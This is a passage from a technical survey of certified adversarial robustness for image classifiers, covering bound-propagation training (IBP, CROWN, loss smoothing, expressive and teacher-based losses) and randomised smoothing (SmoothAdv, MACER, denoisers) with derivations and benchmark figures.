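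Linear bounds avoid the problem by keeping each neuron as an expression in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. The best-known version, CROWN (also called DeepPoly), is exact here as long as both neurons stay positive. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. At ε = 0.2, for example, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.7, and the upper line is 0.875(x₁ − x₂) + 0.0875.

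| ε | True worst-case margin | Linear bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.5 |

Both methods are convex relaxations, which replace the graph of each ReLU with a larger convex region. IBP uses a box, which is the loosest choice and requires the least computation.

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Training on a tighter bound should work better. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at ε = 0.3, always with cross-entropy. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

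| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact linear layers, boxes at each ReLU) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals inside, linear bounds at the end) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox's lower result comes from its trained weights, because hBox is provably tighter than IBP. If IBP certifies 86.8% of images with some weights, hBox certifies at least as many with the same weights. So there are weights that would beat 83.7% under hBox, but gradient descent did not find them.

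Jovanović and colleagues trace this to the loss surface (the loss as a function of the weights), which some relaxations make discontinuous. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For w between 0 and 1, CROWN's lower bound on the output is w. At w = 0, CROWN switches to a different lower line and the bound jumps to 1, which is the true minimum. If training tries to lower this bound starting from w = 0.1, it follows the gradient and reduces w, but the bound jumps from almost 0 to 1 when w reaches 0, which the gradient does not reflect. IBP gives the correct value of 1 throughout this range.

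A surface with jumps is also non-smooth, meaning no constant limits how fast the loss can change. The remaining problem is sensitivity, because small changes to the weights bend the surface and create poor local minima where descent can get stuck. Linear bounds are prone to this because the slopes of their lines, such as 0.875 above, depend on the weights of earlier layers, and the method multiplies these slopes from layer to layer.

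The shape of the loss causes none of this. Replacing cross-entropy with a ramp would limit any jump in the loss to a height of 1, but the bound would still be discontinuous.

### Smoothing the loss surface

Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by Gaussian noise. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original does not grow too fast, and that its local minima are shallower. In the one-neuron example, noise with standard deviation 0.1 turns the cliff at w = 0 into a slope. The smoothed bound is 0.54 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum of about 0.22 near w = 0.17. Descent from the right now stops near that minimum instead of passing w = 0.

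On a small convolutional network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the bad minimum in CROWN's loss in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened almost all of the loss surface.

The average cannot be computed exactly for a real network, so two methods are used to estimate it. One of them, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves towards whichever side has the lower loss. It needs no gradient, so it can train on bounds that have none. The table gives certified accuracy for PGPE with 256 samples per step, starting from an adversarially trained network. The same strong verifier certified all the networks.

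| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, the tighter bound gives better results in every row, so the paradox depends on the optimiser. But at the two larger radii, IBP with an ordinary gradient is still the best of the four combinations. PGPE is a crude optimiser, since its 256 samples explore only 128 directions in a space with one dimension per weight, which probably explains why IBP does worse with it in every row.

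Randomised gradient smoothing averages the ordinary gradient over two noisy copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE but does not account for jumps. In the one-neuron example, the gradient is 1 on one side of the jump and 0 on the other, so the average is never negative and cannot move the weight back across the jump. The method still helped in practice. On a network with 1.25 million weights, CROWN with this method certified 59.34% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 56.36% for a strong IBP-based method on the same network. CROWN needs too much computation for the 17-million-weight network behind the best published results, which all use interval bounds.

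### Between the attack and the bound

Training on IBP alone costs accuracy on unaltered images because the network must keep its intervals narrow everywhere, so the strongest methods also train on attacks. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if a single setting α moves it continuously from the loss at the attack (α = 0) up to the loss at the interval bound (α = 1). They tested three simple ones:

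- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight α on the interval loss.
- CC-IBP averages the two margins in the same way and takes the loss of the result.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses.

Suppose an image has a margin of 1 under attack and an interval bound of −20. The logistic loss is 0.31 for the attack and 20 for the bound. With α = 0.01, the combined loss is 0.51 in MTL-IBP, 0.37 in CC-IBP and 0.33 in Exp-IBP, so the same α adds very different amounts to the attack loss.

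After careful tuning, all three methods reached similar results, as did SABR, an earlier expressive method that propagates intervals from a small box around the attack point. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the three improved on the best earlier results by at least 8.58 points in accuracy on unaltered images and 3.93 points in certified accuracy. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best α was about 0.01 at radius 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255.

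The difference comes from the verifier used after training. A complete verifier splits each undecided ReLU into its two linear pieces and bounds each case separately, a procedure called branch and bound. At small radii this can tighten loose interval bounds, so training needs only a small weight on the interval loss. At large radii there are too many cases to split, so training has to make the network easy to certify.

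How closely the loss for a given α matches the true worst-case loss evidently does not determine how well it works for training here. De Palma and colleagues compared the two on held-out images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per rival class to approximate the true value. The best models had training losses above that value at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

### Learning from a teacher, and the current figures

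Two 2026 methods use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term to CC-IBP that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255 it raised accuracy on unaltered images by a percentage point but did not measurably change certified accuracy. Within the time limit, the verifier certified the teachers themselves on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images at 2/255 and on none at 8/255.

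AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead works on the outputs, combining the interval loss with a term that trains the student's class probabilities under attack to match the teacher's on the unaltered image. Cross-entropy with a hard label keeps falling as the margin grows, but the matching term is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the true class 0.8 and a rival 0.1, that margin over the rival is ln 8, or about 2.1.

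The table lists accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy. The IBP and MTL-IBP rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which retuned older methods with an automated search of 300 trials each. SortNet is a rival design with Lipschitz constant 1 and does not use bound propagation.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
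|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18%; 55.99% | 50.98%; 35.35% | 32.12%; 21.60% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87%; 64.54% | 54.18%; 35.27% | 39.75%; 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55%; 64.60% | 55.13%; 35.52% | 43.78%; 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%; 65.08% | 53.69%; 35.84% | 40.06%; 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72%; 56.94% | 54.84%; 40.39% | 25.69%; 18.18% |

On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies 14.12% at 1/255.

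The best methods on CIFAR-10 are within half a point of each other, and I would not read much into their order. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings and got 59.80% at 2/255, nearly five points below De Palma's figure. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies more images than either teacher-based method. De Palma tuned on the test images, as is common in this field, and so did Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments. When they tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the results were nearly always worse.

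At 8/255, plain IBP, a method from 2018, is within half a point of every later interval-based method in the table when retuned. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based training has stalled at large radii, and De Palma suspects a fundamental limit of ReLU networks at those radii. The ℓ∞-distance networks of the previous section, trained partly on the ramp, reach 40.06% certified accuracy at 8/255. SortNet does equally well, which suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the lead over interval-based training.

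### Could a bounded loss sit on the bound?

The methods above all apply cross-entropy to the propagated bound, so their results do not show how a ramp or sigmoid loss would perform. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) comes closest to a bounded objective. It propagates intervals over a network's weights instead of its inputs, and optimises a "soft accuracy", a differentiable stand-in for the share of correct answers. This is a bounded loss if "soft accuracy" has its usual meaning, the average probability of the true class. But the method is meant to preserve a model's performance when its weights change, not to certify the model against altered inputs.

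In theory, the ramp loss can replace cross-entropy, because its value at a lower bound on the margin is never below its value at the true worst case. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP remain expressive with the ramp loss. Exp-IBP does not work with it, because Exp-IBP needs a loss that is always positive and the ramp loss reaches 0.

The main argument against the ramp and sigmoid losses is that nearly every image would start training in their flat region. Consider an untrained layer with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 in random order. Typical values keep their size because the random signs mostly cancel, but interval widths add up without cancelling and grow tenfold. ReLU cuts off the negative half, which leaves a factor of about five. After six layers the intervals are more than 10,000 times as wide as the perturbation, and at ε = 2/255 the bound on the margin is in the negative hundreds. There the ramp's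 slope is zero and the sigmoid's is practically zero, while cross-entropy's is still almost −1.

Current training recipes already reduce this problem, through measures adopted for cross-entropy. They start from specially scaled weights that keep the intervals from exploding, and they raise the training radius gradually from 0. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CC-Dist uses 80 of its 160 epochs for this increase. While the radius is near 0, the bound is close to the ordinary margin, so if a ramp loss were introduced after a warm start, many images would fall on its sloping part.

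The argument for the ramp is that cross-entropy puts much of its gradient on images that the network will never certify. The slope of cross-entropy is −0.95 for an image whose bound is stuck at −3, twice the slope for an image at 0.1, which is barely certified and easily lost. At 8/255, about 64% of the test images are not certified. The ramp would give no gradient to images that are far from being certified or to those whose margins already exceed ρ.

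It is hard to tell from an interval bound whether an image is hopeless, though, because at small radii a good network may have very negative interval bounds on images that branch and bound can certify. How the ramp enters the loss therefore matters a great deal. Suppose again that an image has an attack margin of 1 and an interval bound of −20, with α = 0.01 and a ramp of width 1. Under MTL-IBP both terms are flat, so the image contributes no gradient. CC-IBP first averages the margins to 0.79, which is on the slope, so the gradient still reaches the interval bound. For an experiment, CC-IBP with a ramp and a small, decaying share of cross-entropy looks like the version to try, since that mixture made the ramp work in ℓ∞-distance networks.

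I expect any gain from a bounded loss at 8/255 to be small. AD-CERT's network there has an accuracy of 36.69% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 35.84%, so better certification could add less than a point. The gap is larger on unaltered images, where the network's accuracy is 53.69% and its teacher's is 73.55%. To gain more, a bounded loss would have to recover some of that accuracy, perhaps by no longer forcing narrow intervals on images that the network cannot certify anyway.

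## Randomised smoothing: how added noise turns the 0-1 loss into a sigmoid

Bound propagation follows a perturbation through every layer of a network, so its bounds tend to loosen as networks grow. Randomised smoothing instead treats the network as a black box. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the class with the most votes. The vote share determines a certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tight form of this certificate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For a linear classifier, averaging the 0-1 loss over the noise produces a sigmoid-shaped loss.

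### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose the network, called the base classifier, gives the top class to a noisy copy with probability p and the runner-up with probability q. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since q is at most 1 − p, this radius is at least

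σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

which is the two-class bound. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. If the runner-up has only 5% of the votes, the full formula gives 0.73. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the two-class bound gives nothing when p is one half or less, although the full formula still can. With shares of 45% and 20%, it gives 0.18.

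Cohen and colleagues prove the two-class bound by finding the base classifier that loses the most votes when an adversary moves the input by a distance d. Among all base classifiers with vote share p at the original input, this one is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the bound holds for networks of any size.

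Nobody can compute a deep network's vote shares exactly, so the certificate is probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to pick the candidate class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, because even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the true share could be slightly below 1.

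### The sigmoid in the linear case

Take a linear classifier with unit weights and an input with margin m. The noise changes the margin by a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The classifier gets a noisy copy wrong when this change pushes the margin below 0, so

average 0-1 loss over the noise = Φ(−m/σ).

Unlike the 0-1 loss, this average is smooth and slopes downward at every margin, but it still stays between 0 and 1. The table uses σ = 0.5.

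| Margin m | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the noise, Φ(−m/σ) | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Slope of the average | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.48 | −0.11 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(m/0.294)) | 0.968 | 0.846 | 0.500 | 0.154 | 0.032 |

A sigmoid loss of width 0.59σ stays within 0.01 of this average at every margin, but the average saturates even faster. At margin −2, its slope is about −0.0003, compared with −0.004 for the sigmoid.

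Because Φ(−m/σ) + Φ(m/σ) = 1, the noisy 0-1 loss is symmetric and therefore fails the calibration test for linear classifiers. Adversarial training shifts the loss by ε to Φ((ε − m)/σ), which passes the test for every ε > 0.

For a two-class linear classifier, the correct class gets a share p = Φ(m/σ) of the votes, where m is the input's margin. The certificate inverts this sigmoid to get the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) = m, which is the exact distance to the boundary and doesn't depend on the noise level. For example, an input with margin 0.64 gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and 99.5% at σ = 0.25, but the radius is 0.64 both times. Smoothing also leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

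### What carries over to deep networks

The radius formula and part of its interpretation as a margin hold for any base classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a function takes values between 0 and 1 and h is its average over the noise, then σ·Φ⁻¹(h) changes by at most the distance the input moves. Transformed this way, each class score of a smoothed network has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The certified radius is half the margin between the top two transformed scores, the same rule as for the ℓ∞-distance networks.

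Three properties of the linear case do not carry over:

- **The vote can differ from the network.** The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base network may still be fragile.
- **The radius can be far too small.** Cohen and colleagues construct an example on a line with σ = 1. If the base classifier answers −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 elsewhere, the majority answer is +1 everywhere, so no perturbation can change it. At 0, however, the vote is only 54% and the certified radius is 0.1.
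- **The noise level matters.** *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that when a class occupies a narrow region, the certified radius rises with σ at first, then falls to zero as the noise pushes most copies out of the region.

Deep networks generally need an extra assumption for the loss under noise to be a sigmoid of the margin at the original input. Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, treat the network's scores under noise as Gaussian, which gives a vote share of Φ(mean margin / standard deviation of the margin). A mean margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a share of 93%, and a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. The assumption becomes accurate as layers get very wide, but it is an approximation for real networks. Zhen and colleagues use it to avoid sampling during training, which ran about five times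 as fast on CIFAR-10 with slightly lower accuracy.

### Training on noisy copies

A network trained only on clean images usually classifies noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues add noise of the same σ to the training images and minimise cross-entropy. Their justification starts from the goal of maximising the logarithm of the vote share. Votes have no useful gradient, so they replace each vote with the probability p_j that the network gives the true class on noisy copy j. By Jensen's inequality,

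−ln(average of p_j) ≤ average of (−ln p_j),

and the right-hand side is cross-entropy on noisy copies. The two sides can be far apart. If two copies have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.69 and the right-hand side is 1.20. A single badly misclassified copy can make cross-entropy arbitrarily large, but it costs the smoothed classifier only one vote.

Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv trains the smoothed classifier adversarially. For each image, it searches for the perturbation within ε that maximises −ln(average of p_j), then minimises cross-entropy on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Averaging before taking the logarithm can change which perturbation the attack selects. Suppose one perturbation gives three noisy copies correct-class probabilities of 0.4 each, and another gives them 0.95, 0.95 and 0.001. With two classes, only the first makes the smoothed classifier wrong.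 Maximising the average of −ln p_j selects the second, with a loss of 2.34 against 0.92. The correct objective selects the first, with 0.92 against 0.46.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for the best model at each ℓ2 radius. The models in the last row also used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and cross-entropy | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
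| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv, extra images | 80 | 63 | 40 | 29 | 19 |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255. The best SmoothAdv model has a certified accuracy of 68.2% at that radius. This is still higher than the 65% that the best bound-propagation networks of 2026 reach, although SmoothAdv's certificates are probabilistic. At 8/255, the equivalent ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and SmoothAdv certifies about 25%, compared with 35% for bound propagation and 40% for ℓ∞-distance networks.

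### Maximising the radius with a hinge

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the radius into the loss directly, so training needs no attack. They split the certified error into images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong and images that it gets right with a radius below ε. Each part has its own term:

−ln(average of p_j) + λ · max(r₀ − R, 0) · [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0].

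R is the certified radius and r₀ is a target slightly above ε. A count of votes among sampled noisy copies has zero gradient almost everywhere, so Zhai and colleagues compute R from averaged softmax probabilities, for which the radius formula still holds. They use 16 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

They chose a hinge because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as its argument approaches 1. It is 2.5 at 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. The hinge keeps the slope finite by removing an image from the robustness term once R reaches r₀. In their experiments r₀ is 4σ, just above the largest radius that sampling can certify, 3.8σ, so the term still trains almost every correctly classified image toward a larger radius. The unbounded slope is mostly a numerical problem. The softmax slope shrinks about as fast as the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows, so the gradient with respect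 to the network's scores stays bounded, but a probability that rounds to 1 gives an infinite radius.

Restricting the hinge to correctly classified examples makes it behave like a ramp. The table shows the terms for two classes with σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and r₀ = 1, the CIFAR-10 settings. For simplicity, both terms use the same average probability.

| Average probability of the true class | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
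|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius for the true class | none | none | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Classification term | 2.30 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Robustness term | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 12 × ramp loss of the radius, width 1 | 12 | 12 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

The last two rows are equal on every correct answer. On wrong answers they differ by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient, so under gradient descent the robustness term is equivalent to a ramp loss of the radius. Like the clipped hinge on ℓ∞-distance networks, it has no gradient on misclassified images and needs a second loss term. The logarithmic term supplies that gradient, and Zhai and colleagues keep it at full weight throughout training.

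MACER's version also has a flaw that a true ramp avoids. Its total loss jumps from 0.71 to 12.6 when an image becomes correctly classified, so a classifier that gets every image wrong can have a lower loss than one that gets every image right. The jump doesn't affect the gradient steps, but it makes training loss an unreliable measure of how good the classifier is.

The next table compares the three methods at σ = 0.5. It gives certified accuracy in percent at four ℓ2 radii and the average certified radius, with wrong answers counted as 0.

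| Data and training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise and cross-entropy | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 | 0.491 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 50 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 0.709 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 66 | 53 | 38 | 19 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet, noise and cross-entropy | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet, MACER | 64 | 53 | 43 | 31 | 0.831 |

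MACER has a higher average radius than SmoothAdv and does better at small radii, but SmoothAdv does better at large radii. MACER also trains faster. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it took 118 hours on four GPUs, compared with 193 for SmoothAdv.

### Later losses and the images they give up on

Later training losses kept raising the average radius, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that much of this progress came from neglecting hard images. An image with a vote share below one half adds nothing to the average, while raising a share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as raising one from 0 to 0.76.

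The size of the gradient measures how strongly each method trains on easy images (vote share above one half) compared with hard ones. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Consistency adds a penalty when noisy copies of an image get different predictions, SmoothMix calibrates the smoothed classifier's confidence, and CAT-RS applies different losses to easy and hard images.

| Training | Average radius | Gradient on easy images ÷ gradient on hard images |
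|---|---|---|
| Noise and cross-entropy | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.76 | 4.28 |

Sun and colleagues then returned to plain noise training, but discarded hard images after a warm-up, sampled images with large radii more often, and picked the most damaging noise for easy images. These changes gave the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at the time.

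The ramp loss encourages the same behaviour, since it is flat for images far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Neglecting these images is sensible if only certified accuracy at one radius matters, but Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system with a high average radius could consistently fail on some people's faces. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares instead of the average radius.

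### Denoisers and certified accuracy up to 2026

The largest gain on ImageNet came without a robust training loss. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a trained denoiser before an ordinary pretrained classifier, so the classifier receives nearly clean images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser and retrains nothing. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.5.

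| Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise and cross-entropy (2019) | 49% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56% |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | about 41% |
| MACER (2020) | 57% |
| Diffusion denoiser and standard classifier (2022) | 71% |

Smoothing also achieves much higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019, while the 2026 network LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. However, each smoothing certificate takes about 100,000 network evaluations and has a small chance of being wrong.

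Using one σ for all images remains a limitation because a small σ caps the certified radius and a large σ destroys detail. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each input and proves that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed network selects σ, with a certified radius within which the selection stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. It increases inference computation by about 60%.

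*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It reports almost ten times faster certification. For ℓ1 perturbations of radius 1 on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 82.0%, against 59.4% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At radius 3, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. A deep network is not linear over the range of the noise, so a radius computed this way is guaranteed only if the error of the linear approximation is also bounded.
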